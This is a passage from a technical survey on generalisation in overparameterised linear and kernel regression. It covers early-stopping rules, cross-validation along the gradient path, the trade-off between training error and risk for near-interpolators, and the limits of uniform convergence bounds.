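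SGD gains this advantage over gradient descent only at around $10^{30}$ examples. With a million examples and the theorem's step sizes, SGD's excess risk is at least 75% of the signal's variance, compared with about 4% for the noiseless interpolator. The example rules out any general theorem ranking gradient descent above SGD, but it gives no practical reason to prefer SGD.

### When the last model fails but an earlier one succeeds

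In the power-law table, the variance of the interpolator does not shrink as $n$ grows. Random inputs give a similar result. Benign overfitting requires many weak directions with variances similar enough to spread the fitted noise thinly, and a fixed power law with $a>1$ does not meet this condition.

Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization*, require only that the excess risk tends to zero somewhere on the optimisation path. For a fixed covariance with infinitely many features, they prove that this happens whenever the training time tends to infinity more slowly than $n$. The true weights must have a finite norm, the inputs must have finite total variance, and the eigenvalues must satisfy a mild condition, which holds for all power laws with $a>1$.

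Any time in this range works, so the theorem also gives a crude rule, which is to stop at $t=\sqrt n$. This rule requires no estimate of the noise or the signal, and the excess risk tends to zero on every such problem. Convergence can be slow, however. For $a=2$ and $r=\frac12$, the bias bound at this time is of order $n^{-1/2}$, whereas the optimal rate is $n^{-2/3}$.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much the stopping time matters in simulations with 100 examples and 1,000 Gaussian features. With eigenvalues $i^{-2}$, the average excess risk was 0.21 at the best stopping time and 43.5 at the minimum-norm interpolator. With eigenvalues $i^{-3}$, it was 0.077 and 10.4, respectively. The lower figures are oracle results, since finding the best stopping time required the true risk.

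### When stopping helps under label noise

Fitting noisy labels does not always require early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová find exactly when it does in a classification problem where the inputs are uniform on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. A fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels follow the sign of a random linear function, and the rest are random signs. They train by kernel gradient flow with squared loss, and let the number of training examples $n$ grow in proportion to $d$. The test error is the fraction of fresh inputs for which the predicted label differs from the sign of the linear function.

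Their kernels depend on the inputs only through the inner product $u=x^\top x'/d$. Write the kernel as $\kappa(u)$. In high dimensions, different inputs are almost perpendicular, so the kernel matrix is close to

$$\mu_1^2\,\frac{XX^\top}{d}+\mu_\star^2 I,\qquad \mu_1^2=\kappa'(0),\qquad \mu_\star^2=\kappa(1)-\kappa(0)-\kappa'(0),$$

apart from a constant term that does not affect the errors. The first part of the kernel learns the linear rule. The second part lets the model fit each training label individually, with almost no effect on predictions elsewhere.

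The second part therefore works like a built-in ridge penalty. When training has converged, predictions on fresh inputs use the filter $s/(s+b)$ with $b=\mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$, where $s$ is an eigenvalue of $XX^\top/d$. The best value of $b$ is

$$b_c=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1 .$$

This is the ratio of the label variance that a linear function cannot predict to the variance that it can. If $b\ge b_c$, the kernel already regularises enough, and the test error falls until the model interpolates. If $b<b_c$, the test error reaches its minimum at a finite time and then rises. The boundary does not depend on $n/d$ or on the size of the starting coefficients.

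For a Gaussian kernel as wide as the radius of the sphere, $b=e-2\approx0.72$, so stopping helps when more than 4.4% of the labels are random. If the kernel is narrower by a factor of $\sqrt2$, $b$ is about 2.19 and the threshold rises to 30%.

At $b=b_c$, the interpolator has a lower test error than any other kernel in the family achieves at any stopping time. When $b<b_c$, an explicit ridge penalty of $\mu_1^2(b_c-b)$ achieves the same minimum, but early stopping always leaves the error slightly higher. Ridge does better because the true rule is equally likely to point in any direction, as under Ali and colleagues' spherical prior. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' theorem, which allows gradient descent to be worse by a constant factor.

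The benefit of stopping can also be small. For the kernel with $\mu_1/\mu_\star=\tan(\pi/5)$, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot the gain from stopping across sample sizes and noise levels, with contours from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. A user who knows $\varepsilon$ could use the boundary to decide whether to stop early at all. The best stopping time is an oracle quantity, and the paper notes that choosing it in practice would require validation data.

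### A stopping rule from the kernel's eigenvalues

Raskutti and colleagues turned the balance between bias and variance into a rule that needs no validation data. It replaces both quantities with bounds and stops when the variance bound becomes too large:

1. Compute the eigenvalues $s_1,\dots,s_n$ of $K/n$.
2. Estimate the noise level $\sigma$.
3. Add up the step sizes so far to get the training time $t$.
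4. Stop at the last step for which

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\min\{1,\,ts_i\}\;\le\;\frac{1}{4e^2\,t}.$$

The left side is an upper bound on the variance and rises with $t$. The right side falls at the same rate as the bias bound, but with a smaller constant. The original condition uses the local empirical Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well functions of limited size can fit random noise. Squaring that inequality and multiplying by $\sigma^2t$ gives the form above.

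With high probability, the prediction error at the training inputs is at most $4/(et)$ at every step up to the stopping time. For many kernels, the error at the stopping time is within a constant factor of the best worst-case rate. If the eigenvalues decay like $i^{-a}$, for example, the error is of order $(\sigma^2/n)^{a/(a+1)}$, which is the optimal rate for $r=\frac12$. If the kernel has only $m$ nonzero eigenvalues, the error is of order $\sigma^2m/n$. Both rates also hold on fresh inputs.

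The rule requires the noise level $\sigma$, and its constants assume that the true function has norm at most 1 in the kernel's function space. If the norm is $R$, dividing the labels by $R$ restores the assumption and changes the noise level to $\sigma/R$, so a user needs a rough estimate of this ratio. A user cannot read $R$ directly from the training data, because any finite dataset is consistent with functions of arbitrarily large norm. A wrong value changes the constants but not the power of $n$.

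Even with the right values, the rule stops too early. In the power-law case with 1,000 examples, it stops at $t\approx7$, where the error bound is 0.0285, compared with 0.0105 at $t=50$. The ratio stays bounded as $n$ grows, so the rate is still optimal. The rule also does not benefit from smoothness beyond $r=\frac12$, because its bias bound uses only the norm.

After the stopping time, Raskutti and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected error of

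$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4n}\sum_i\min\{1,ts_i\}.$$

Their proof supports this bound only if each minimum is squared, because the variance depends on the square of the filter. If the true function is zero and all the eigenvalues equal $1/n$, the stated bound fails just after the stopping time. If the eigenvalues follow a power law with $a>1$, the sums with and without the squares are of the same order, and late in training they agree. Training indefinitely still leaves an error of at least $\sigma^2/4$ when all the eigenvalues are positive.

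Raskutti and colleagues compared their stopping rule with two other usable rules on the function with a single kink, averaging 10,000 simulations at each of several sample sizes from 10 to 300. The first alternative trains on half the examples and stops when the error on the other half first rises. The second uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which adds a correction for fitted noise to the training error. Both this estimate and their rule require the noise variance, which they estimated from the data. Their rule had the lowest error of the three when $n$ was above 50. However, the true function belonged to the kernel's space in these simulations, and they warn that the other methods may be more robust when it does not.

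They also proved that kernel ridge regression attains the same rates if its penalty is chosen using the same kind of inequality. In favour of early stopping, they point out that each gradient step takes about $n^2$ operations, while solving for one ridge penalty takes about $n^3$. But computing all the eigenvalues also takes about $n^3$ operations, and once the eigenvectors are known too, one can evaluate any point on either path with little further computation. Early stopping therefore saves time only if a fast approximation to the eigenvalues is good enough.

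### Cross-validation along the path

Cross-validation avoids estimating the noise or the norm. Leave-one-out cross-validation trains the model $n$ times, each time without one of the examples, and averages the squared errors on the omitted examples. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) is a cheap approximation that needs only one fit. It divides the training error by the square of the average unfitted fraction. For gradient flow, this gives

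$$\mathrm{GCV}(t)=\frac{\hat L(\beta(t))}{\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-ts_i}\Big)^2},$$

where the sum runs over all $n$ eigenvalues of $XX^\top/n$, including zeros.

GCV and leave-one-out both estimate the risk of ridge correctly in high dimensions. *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (Patil, Wu and Tibshirani, 2024) proves that GCV fails for early stopping, even though the two paths are close. The proof lets $n$ and $p$ grow in proportion and assumes independent standard Gaussian features and a correct linear model. Even in this favourable case, GCV fails to converge to the true risk at almost every training time.

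GCV fails worst when $p>n$. Late in training, nearly all the remaining error lies in the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. If these make up a fraction $q$ of all directions, the numerator of GCV is proportional to $q$ and the denominator to $q^2$, so the estimate grows like $1/q$. As training continues, $q$ shrinks to zero and GCV tends to infinity, although the true risk stays finite. Under ridge, the unfitted fractions shrink at the same rate in every direction as $\lambda\to0$, so GCV converges to a finite value. In a simulation with 3,000 examples and 6,000 features, GCV moved far from the true risk, while leave-one-out stayed close to it throughout.

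GCV derives from an exact shortcut for ridge. Suppose we remove example $i$, fit the model, and then add the example back with the model's own prediction as its label. The new example has zero error, so the ridge solution does not change. This makes it possible to compute the leave-one-out error from the full fit as

$$\frac{y_i-x_i^\top\hat\beta}{1-H_{ii}},$$

where $H$ is the matrix that turns training labels into predictions. GCV replaces $H_{ii}$ with its average over the examples.

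For gradient descent, the prediction for the left-out example changes during training. If we add the example with its final prediction as the label, its error is nonzero at earlier steps, so it affects the path. Suppose two examples have the same input, $x=1$, and we leave out the first. At $t=2$, gradient flow predicts $0.632\,y_2$ for it, but the shortcut gives $0.762\,y_2$. Patil and colleagues show that the correct construction must update the added label at every step.

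Patil and colleagues prove that the leave-one-out error estimate itself does converge to the true risk uniformly along the path, so choosing the step with the lowest estimate gives asymptotically the same risk as the oracle choice. The true function need not be linear, but it must not change too abruptly, and the features and noise must satisfy a concentration condition that includes Gaussian distributions. The total training time must stay bounded, and the number of steps must grow slightly more slowly than $n$.

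This is the strongest guarantee for a usable rule here, because it matches the best risk and not just its rate. It also applies when $n$ and $p$ are comparable, where the best model may be a near-interpolator. But the theorem shows only that the difference in risk tends to zero. If the best model's excess risk also tends to zero, as in the power-law examples, leave-one-out could still choose a model whose excess risk shrinks more slowly.

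The main drawback is that running $k$ steps for each omitted example takes about $n^3k$ operations when $p$ is comparable to $n$. Patil and colleagues derive an exact recursion that reduces this to about $n^3+n^2k+nk^2$, which is still too many for large datasets.

### A rule from a bound on the absolute error

Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, stop when a uniform convergence bound reaches its first minimum. For a linear model with weights $\beta$, the bound on the expected absolute error is

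$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|y_i-x_i^\top\beta|+\frac{2C\|\beta\|_2}{\sqrt n}+\text{a constant},$$

where $C^2$ is an upper bound on the mean squared length of the inputs. During training, the first term tends to fall and the second to rise. They use absolute errors because the corresponding bound for squared errors multiplies the norm term by a limit on the largest possible error, which is usually unknown.

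Gradient flow minimises the squared loss, so its path has an explicit formula. With this formula, one can estimate the minimum of the bound by solving one equation, without running gradient descent. The stopping rule doesn't require knowing the noise level or assuming a particular distribution for the data, but the examples must be independent and their inputs and labels must be bounded.

One test of the rule used images of handwritten digits, with ten features from a trained network and 10,000 examples. For telling 3 from 5, the rule chose step 342, and the test error was lowest at step 356. The mean absolute test error was 0.1166 at both steps and 0.1172 after training to convergence, so the choice of stopping time hardly mattered. On heavy-tailed synthetic data with 256 features and 16,384 examples, the rule chose step 45, and the best step was 46. With only 512 examples, it chose step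 0.

Hoang and colleagues report that the method fails when there are more features than examples. A short calculation for independent features of unit variance shows why. In this case $C=\sqrt p$, so the norm term is $2\sqrt{p/n}\,\|\beta\|_2$. Weights $\beta$ can reduce the average absolute training error below that of the zero model by at most $\sqrt{s_1}\,\|\beta\|_2$, which is about $(1+\sqrt{p/n})\|\beta\|_2$ for large $n$ and $p$. When $p>n$, the norm term is larger than this maximum reduction, so the bound is lowest before training starts. The bound is still valid, but its constant is too large for it to be useful in choosing a stopping time for an overparameterised model.

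## Exact high-dimensional limits for near-interpolators

The rates in the previous section apply to models whose training error approaches the noise floor as $n$ grows. Wang and colleagues instead fix the training error below the noise floor, for instance at a third of it, and calculate the risk. They study ridge regression on a linear model with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and true weights of bounded norm. The inputs are Gaussian, with covariance eigenvalues $\mu_i=i^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha>1$. $n$ and $p$ tend to infinity, and $p/n$ tends to a constant or infinity. In this limit, the training error and the risk depend only on $\sigma^2$, $\alpha$, $p/n$ and the penalty.

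### The effective penalty

Weak directions add to the explicit penalty $\lambda$, as before, and the effective penalty $\kappa$ that results is the positive solution of

$$\kappa=\lambda+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^p\frac{\kappa\mu_i}{\mu_i+\kappa}.$$ Averaged over training sets, ridge learns a fraction $\mu_i/(\mu_i+\kappa)$ of the true weight in direction $i$. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, call this fraction the learnability of the direction. They prove that the learnabilities add up to exactly $n$ when $\lambda=0$ and to less than $n$ otherwise, so the directions compete for a fixed total.

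A near-interpolator fits a number of directions comparable to $n$, and the $n$-th direction has variance $n^{-\alpha}$. The penalty must therefore shrink at that rate. Write $\lambda=rn^{-\alpha}$ and $\kappa=kn^{-\alpha}$, so that $k$ is the effective regulariser on a scale that does not change with $n$. With $x=i/n$, the sums over directions become integrals:

$$I(k)=\int_0^{p/n}\frac{dx}{1+kx^\alpha},\qquad J(k)=\int_0^{p/n}\frac{dx}{(1+kx^\alpha)^2}.$$

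The learnabilities sum to $nI$, which acts as the number of directions that the model fits, and their squares sum to $nJ$. The equation for $\kappa$ becomes $r=k(1-I)$. The explicit penalty is therefore a fraction $1-I$ of the effective penalty, and the rest comes from the directions themselves.

### Training error and risk

Wang and colleagues obtain the limiting risk $L$ and training error $\tau$ as

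$$L=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-J},\qquad \tau=\frac{\sigma^2(1-I)^2}{1-J}.$$

The true weights do not appear, because the unlearned signal contributes at most $\kappa\|\beta^*\|^2/4$ before division by $1-J$, and $\kappa$ tends to zero. All the excess risk comes from fitted noise. By a formula of Simon and colleagues, the component of the predictions along direction $i$ has variance $L/n$ times the squared learnability of that direction. Summing over directions gives an excess risk of $JL$, so $L=\sigma^2+JL$, which is the first formula.

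The second formula explains why generalised cross-validation works for ridge. The average unfitted fraction tends to $1-I$, so dividing the training error by the square of this fraction gives the risk. Simon and colleagues derived their equations heuristically, by treating the features as independent Gaussians. Earlier work had proved the equations for a linear model with Gaussian inputs.

The integrals simplify when there are far more features than examples. As $p/n\to\infty$, integration by parts gives

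$$J=\Big(1-\frac1\alpha\Big)I .$$

When $\alpha=2$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $I=0.5$, $J=0.25$, the training error is $0.25/0.75=0.33$ and the risk is $1/0.75=1.33$. If $I$ rises to 0.8, the training error falls to 0.067 and the risk rises to 1.67. At $I=1$ the explicit penalty is zero, so the model interpolates and its risk is 2.

Eliminating $I$ gives a direct relation between the two errors:

$$\frac1\alpha\,L+\Big(1-\frac1\alpha\Big)\sqrt{\tau L}=\sigma^2 .$$

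A weighted average of the risk and the geometric mean of the two errors thus equals the noise floor. For a near-interpolator, the geometric mean is below the noise floor because $J<I$. Raising $\alpha$ gives this smaller term more weight, so at a fixed training error the risk must rise to keep the average at the noise floor. For example, with $\alpha=4$ and a training error of 0.33, $I=0.560$ and the risk is 1.73 instead of 1.33.

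| Training error | Risk, $\alpha=2$, $p\gg n$ | Risk, $\alpha=4$, $p\gg n$ | Risk, $\alpha=2$, $p=2n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| 0.067 | 1.67 | 2.72 | 2.02 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2.90 |

Faster decay therefore makes the trade-off worse. Wang and colleagues end their theorem by stating the opposite, that the risk decreases with $\alpha$ when everything else is fixed. This must be a slip, since their formula, plots and abstract all agree with the calculation above.

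The last row also agrees with Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), who independently found in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that kernel interpolators with power-law eigenvalues have a limiting risk of $\alpha\sigma^2$. They call this tempered overfitting because the risk stays finite but above the noise floor. Eigenvalues that decay faster than any power can make the risk infinite. For the Laplace kernel and the kernels of wide ReLU networks, inputs on a $d$-dimensional surface give $\alpha=1+1/d$, so an interpolator's excess risk is only $\sigma^2/d$. With $d=10$, the relation above gives a risk of 1.03 at a training error of 0.5 and 1.08 at 0.05, so fitting most of the noise raises the risk only slightly.

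Even so, fitting noise never helps in this model. As $k$ increases, the training error rises and the risk falls, both towards the noise floor. With $\alpha=2$ and 1,000 examples, the near-interpolator with a training error of 0.33 has a penalty of about $5\times10^{-6}$. This corresponds to stopping gradient flow at $t\approx200{,}000$, far later than $t=50$, the best time tried in the previous section's power-law example.

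Simon and colleagues used the same equations, with $1/\lambda$ as the training time, to explain why the test error of neural networks barely depends on the number of examples early in training. While $\lambda$ is much larger than the part of the penalty that comes from the directions, $\kappa$ is close to $\lambda$ for any $n$, so the risk hardly changes with $n$. Later in training, the limited data determine $\kappa$ and longer training has little effect. Near-interpolators lie between these two regimes, where the two parts of the penalty are comparable. In a test with ridge regression on two classes of handwritten digits, the equations closely predicted when the error curves for different sample sizes would separate.

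### Why the norm grows

Wang and colleagues also prove that for any fixed training error below the noise floor, the expected squared norm of the ridge solution grows at least as fast as $n^\alpha$. But the risk tends to a constant.

The variance formula of Simon and colleagues shows where the norm comes from. Dividing the variance of the predictions along direction $i$ by $\mu_i$ gives the variance of the weight itself:

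$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_i)=\frac Ln\cdot\frac{\mu_i}{(\mu_i+\kappa)^2}.$$

In strong directions this is about $L/(n\mu_i)$, so the weights grow as the directions weaken. Their typical size is largest where $\mu_i=\kappa$, and the penalty suppresses them in weaker directions. In the example with $\alpha=2$, $n=1{,}000$ and a training error of 0.33, the typical error is 0.37 in the tenth weight and 5.8 in the weight for direction 318, where $\mu_i\approx\kappa$. The latter weight has little effect on predictions because the inputs have a variance of only $10^{-5}$ in its direction.

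The noise in $n$ labels has no preferred direction, so removing a fixed share of it requires a number of directions proportional to $n$. Most of these have variance of order $n^{-\alpha}$, and only large weights can change the predictions through them. Adding up the variances gives

$$\mathbb E\|\hat\beta\|_2^2\approx n^\alpha\,\frac{L\,(I-J)}{k},$$

apart from a bounded contribution from the signal. In the example the squared norm is about 34,000. With ten times as many examples it would be 3.4 million, while the training error and risk would stay the same.

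The rigorous proof follows a similar route. It discards the signal's contribution, which can only add to the expected squared norm, and keeps

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathbb E\sum_i\frac{s_i}{(s_i+\lambda)^2},$$

where the $s_i$ are the eigenvalues of $X^\top X/n$. When $\lambda=rn^{-\alpha}$, a constant fraction of the $n$ nonzero eigenvalues are of the same order as $\lambda$. Each of these adds a term of order $n^{\alpha-1}$, for a total of order $n^\alpha$. To cover other penalty sequences with the same limiting training error, the authors compare them with a ridge solution whose training error is halfway to the noise floor. The solution that fits more closely must have the larger norm.

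The theorem also applies to early stopping, because a stopped model's norm is at least as large as that of the ridge solution with the same training error. Since $\alpha>1$, the squared norm grows faster than $n$, which casts doubt on bounds proportional to the squared norm divided by $n$.

The observation that motivated this theorem may have a cause other than label noise. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) fitted kernel interpolators to images of clothing, using a kernel derived from a randomly initialised residual network. As the number of examples $n$ grew, the squared norm grew faster than $n$ even though the test error fell. They argue that labels in clean image datasets contain almost no noise, so the norm of the true function must be very large, perhaps infinite. Wang and colleagues instead assume that the true weights have a bounded norm, and in their theorem the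 growth comes entirely from noise. The two explanations are related because signal in directions too weak to learn acts like noise on the rest of the fit.

### Checks on simulated and real data

Wang and colleagues simulated data from the model in the theorem, with exponents between 1.25 and 2.5. Using 5,000 training examples, they set 16 target training errors from 5% to 80% of the noise floor and calculated the penalty for each from the formula. The measured training and test errors were close to the predicted curve. In a second experiment, they fixed the training error at a fifth of the noise floor and varied the number of examples from 200 to 5,000. The squared norm grew roughly as the theorem predicts. These simulations show that the limits are accurate at moderate sample sizes, but they cannot test the theorem's assumptions about the data.

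They then replaced ridge with neural networks of one and five hidden layers, still using data from the linear model. They trained the networks with scikit-learn's default settings and stopped early. With a larger $\alpha$, the norm again grew faster and test error rose more as training error fell from 50% to 5% of the noise floor. In the ridge formula with $p\gg n$, the same change in training error multiplies the risk by 1.40 when $\alpha=2$ and by 1.98 when $\alpha=4$. No theorem covers the networks, so their agreement with the ridge results is only qualitative.

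For real data, Wang and colleagues used two small UCI regression datasets, "forest" and "stock". They applied kernel ridge regression with several kernels derived from wide ReLU networks, varying the number of layers and how many of them were held fixed. The eigenvalues of the kernel matrices roughly followed power laws. On both datasets, the kernel whose eigenvalues decayed fastest had the worst trade-off, as the theory predicts. However, changing the kernel also changes how the true function is spread over the eigen-directions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of decay.

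Mallinar and colleagues tracked a ReLU network with layers of width 500 as it trained on a simpler problem, in which the true function was constant and the labels had unit noise. Training and test error fell together until the training error reached the noise floor. The test error then rose and levelled off at a finite value above the noise floor. The ridge formula gives the same pattern.

Wei and colleagues tested generalised cross-validation, which rests on the same relation between training error and risk as the formula, on larger image datasets with kernels taken from residual networks of up to 101 layers. The method accurately predicted the test error of kernel ridge regression over a wide range of penalties and sample sizes, for both random and pretrained networks. This supports the relation $L=\tau/(1-I)^2$ well beyond Gaussian data, though not the power-law values of $I$ and $J$.

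### A lower bound for every linear predictor

A poor trade-off for ridge could be the fault of ridge itself. Ghosh and Belkin (2022), in *A Universal Trade-off Between the Model Size, Test Loss, and Training Loss*, prove a bound that holds for every method of choosing a linear predictor, including early stopping and even methods that know the true weights. If the training error is always at most $\tau<\sigma^2$, the expected excess risk is at least

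$$\frac np\big(\sigma-\sqrt\tau\big)^2 .$$

The labels must have finite variance, with a noise variance of at least $\sigma^2$ at almost every input. The matrix of training features must have full rank with probability one. The true function need not be linear, and the features may come from a network with random weights, provided the weights do not depend on the training data.

When $p$ is much larger than $n$ and the features are well behaved, the bound follows from a short argument. Let $Z$ be the input matrix rescaled so that every direction has variance 1, and let $b$ be the error in the weights in these coordinates. If the linear model is correct, its excess risk is $\|b\|^2$. The training residuals are $\xi-Zb$, where $\xi$ is the noise. Their root mean square is at most $\sqrt\tau$ and that of $\xi$ is about $\sigma$, so by the triangle inequality the root mean square of $Zb$ is at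 least $\sigma-\sqrt\tau$. Since $ZZ^\top/p$ is close to the identity, $\|Zb\|^2$ is at most about $p\|b\|^2$, which gives the bound. For general $n$ and $p$, Ghosh and Belkin show that the best $b$ is at least as large as a ridge fit of pure noise to the rescaled features, and bound its size for any set of eigenvalues.

An interpolator therefore needs at least 100 times as many features as examples to bring the excess risk down to 1% of the noise variance. A model with a training error of half the noise floor needs at least 8.6 times as many features as examples. An excess risk of order $n^{-a}$ requires either that $p$ grow at least as fast as $n^{1+a}$ or that the training error approach the noise floor.

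Ghosh and Belkin also give the exact minimum for a correct linear model with Gaussian features. This minimum does not depend on the covariance, because the best predictor can rescale the features. The table compares it with ridge for $\alpha=2$, $p=2n$ and $\sigma^2=1$.

| Training error | General lower bound on risk | Exact minimum, Gaussian features | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.41 |
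| 0.067 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 2.02 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.90 |

Most of ridge's excess risk at a training error of 0.33 is thus avoidable in principle, although computing the predictor that attains the minimum requires knowing the covariance, the true weights and the noise. The gap widens with more features. As $p/n$ tends to infinity, both minima tend to the noise floor, while ridge's risk at this training error tends to 1.33. The extra directions have so little variance that ridge barely uses them to fit noise, whereas the ideal predictor uses them all equally. A good near-interpolator therefore needs many more features than examples, but having them is not enough.

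The general bound is loosest when $p=n$. For Gaussian features, the exact minimum excess risk at $p=n$ is $(\sigma^2-\tau)^2/(4\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the training error. With $\sigma^2=1$, this is 0.56 at $\tau=0.25$ and 24.5 at $\tau=0.01$, while the general bounds are 0.25 and 0.81.

### Other estimators and other signals

The formulas with $I$ and $J$ give the risk of ridge, not of gradient flow. When the labels are pure noise, the excess risk is all variance, so the earlier factor of 1.69 at $t=1/\lambda$ also holds on fresh inputs. The ridge model with training error 0.33 and risk 1.33 therefore corresponds to a stopped model whose training error is no higher and whose risk is at most 1.56. These bounds are too loose to show which method has lower risk at equal training error.

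Fitting noise can help when the assumptions about the signal are different. *Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022) studies linear regression in which $p/n$ tends to a constant greater than 1. Its results average over a prior for the true weights, as Ghosh and Belkin note. As the noise variance $\sigma^2$ shrinks, every estimator with a training error of at least a constant times $\sigma^4$ is suboptimal, and its excess prediction error grows at least linearly with the training error. If $\sigma^2=0.01$, then $\sigma^4$ is 1% of the noise variance.

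A threshold of this size can arise under the spherical prior from the section on exact formulas, where the best ridge penalty is proportional to $\sigma^2$. For small penalties and $p>n$, the training error is proportional to the penalty squared, so at the best penalty it is proportional to $\sigma^4$. The signal is spread over more directions than there are examples, so underfitting the labels loses signal. With power-law eigenvalues and bounded true weights, by contrast, the strongest directions contain almost all of the signal's variance, and a model can learn them without fitting much noise.

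Models with the same norm can also have different risks. *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives exact limits for the norm in linear and random-feature regression. Among overparameterised minimum-norm interpolators, the risk rises almost linearly with the norm as the number of features changes. However, a model with fewer parameters than examples can have the same norm as an overparameterised one, and in the paper's results the overparameterised model always has the lower risk.

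## Uniform bounds for models that fit the data exactly

### How a uniform bound works

The formulas in the previous section describe ridge regression with particular covariances. A uniform convergence bound instead covers every model in a set, so it applies to whichever one an algorithm finds.

If we choose a model before seeing the data, its training error is an average of $n$ independent losses and is close to its risk when $n$ is large. This reasoning fails for a trained model, because training selects models whose error happens to be low on that sample. A uniform bound allows for the selection by limiting the gap for the worst model in a set $\mathcal K$:

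$$\sup_{\beta\in\mathcal K}\big(L(\beta)-\hat L(\beta)\big).$$

Rademacher complexity is a standard way to limit this worst gap. It measures how well the models in $\mathcal K$ can follow random signs $\epsilon_i=\pm1$, and is the expected value of

$$\sup_{\beta\in\mathcal K}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i\,x_i^\top\beta .$$

We can estimate the risk from a second sample of $n$ examples. Swapping the $i$-th examples of the two samples reverses the sign of one term in the difference between their average losses but does not change the distribution of that difference, so we can multiply each term by a random sign. If no model's losses correlate strongly with random signs, no model can do much better on one sample than on the other. For a loss that changes by at most $G$ per unit change in the prediction, the expected largest gap between the risk and the training loss is at most $2G$ times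 the complexity.

When $\mathcal K$ is the ball $\|\beta\|_2\le B$, the best $\beta$ points along $\sum_i\epsilon_ix_i$, and the supremum is $B/n$ times the length of that sum. The cross terms average to zero because the signs are independent, so the expected squared length is $n\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2$. The complexity is therefore at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E\|x\|^2}{n}} .$$

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. For a fixed $B$ it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and the risk theorems for early-stopped logistic regression relied on this.

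### The norm needed to fit noise

The previous section showed that fitting noise under a power law takes a norm that grows with $n$. For interpolators, a short argument covers any covariance. Suppose the inputs have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, so that $\mathbb E\|x\|^2=\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$. If $\beta=\beta^*+v$ fits every label, then $Xv=\xi$, and

$$\|\xi\|^2=\xi^\top Xv\le\|X^\top\xi\|\,\|v\| .$$

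The left side is about $n\sigma^2$, and $\|X^\top\xi\|$ is typically at most about $\sigma\sqrt{n\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$. Hence

$$\|v\|\gtrsim\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}} .$$

Substituting this norm for $B$ in the complexity bound gives a value of at least $\sigma$, however large $n$ is, because the growth of the norm cancels the benefit of more data.

For smooth kernels, the norm can grow much faster. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, studied Gaussian-kernel classifiers that label every training example correctly by a fixed margin. If the labels contain noise and the inputs have $d$ dimensions, the norm is at least of order $e^{cn^{1/d}}$ for some constant $c>0$. In 50 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ rises only from 1.15 to 1.32 as $n$ goes from a thousand to a million, so the theorem matters mainly in low dimensions.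 But in their experiments on a 50-dimensional dataset with two well-separated classes, 1% label noise raised the norm more than tenfold, while the test error stayed near the best possible.

Norms can also grow without label noise. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on images of handwritten digits with no added label noise. The test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, but two published norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Training with larger batches made the bounds behave better.

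### The case against uniform bounds

Even a bound that did not grow might be too imprecise. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, considers a two-class problem in which a fraction $q$ of the labels are coin flips and the input determines the rest. An interpolator has zero training error, so the gap equals its error on fresh labels, which is at least $q/2$. Random guessing has an error of $1/2$, so a useful bound on the gap must lie between $q/2$ and $1/2$. Its constant must therefore be right to within a factor of $1/q$, or 1.25 when $q=0.8$. In experiments at this noise level, the test error of an interpolating Laplace kernel stayed very close to the optimum, so good interpolators do exist.

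Belkin also doubts that any such bound could exist, because the capacity term would need to "magically" reflect the noise level. The calculation above suggests how it could do so in regression. Fitting more noise takes a larger norm, so a capacity term based on the fitted model's norm depends on the noise. Whether it reflects the noise level accurately enough is a separate question.

Nagarajan and Kolter's theoretical objection applies even to the smallest set of models that a uniform bound could use. They choose a collection of typical datasets with total probability at least $1-\delta$, and keep only the models that the algorithm produces on those datasets. The bound must then limit $|L-\hat L|$ for every one of these models on every one of these datasets.

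In their linear example, a few features determine the class and a very large number contain only Gaussian noise. One step of gradient descent gives a classifier that scores a fresh example at about 4 in favour of the correct class, and the noise features contribute almost nothing to this score. On a training example those features add about 32, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. Reversing the sign of every noise feature in the training set gives a dataset that is exactly as likely as the original, but the original classifier scores its examples at about $4-32=-28$ and gets them all wrong. If $\delta\le1/4$, some dataset and its reversed copy must both be in the collection, so the bound is close to 1 even though the test error is close to zero.

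The model in this argument has a low risk but a high error on a dataset that it was not trained on. Bartlett and Long (2020) point out in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that proving a model is good requires ruling out the opposite case, a low training error with a high risk. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not cover one-sided bounds, though they argue that existing proof techniques are effectively two-sided. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for gradient descent with explicit regularisation.

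Bartlett and Long's result covers one-sided bounds. They consider any bound on the excess risk that depends only on the fitted model, the sample size $n$ and the confidence level, holds for all sufficiently light-tailed distributions, and does not worsen sharply when $n$ increases by a factor of at most two. For every such bound, there are Gaussian inputs and noisy labels for which the minimum-norm interpolator has excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$, but for most $n$ the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least one half.

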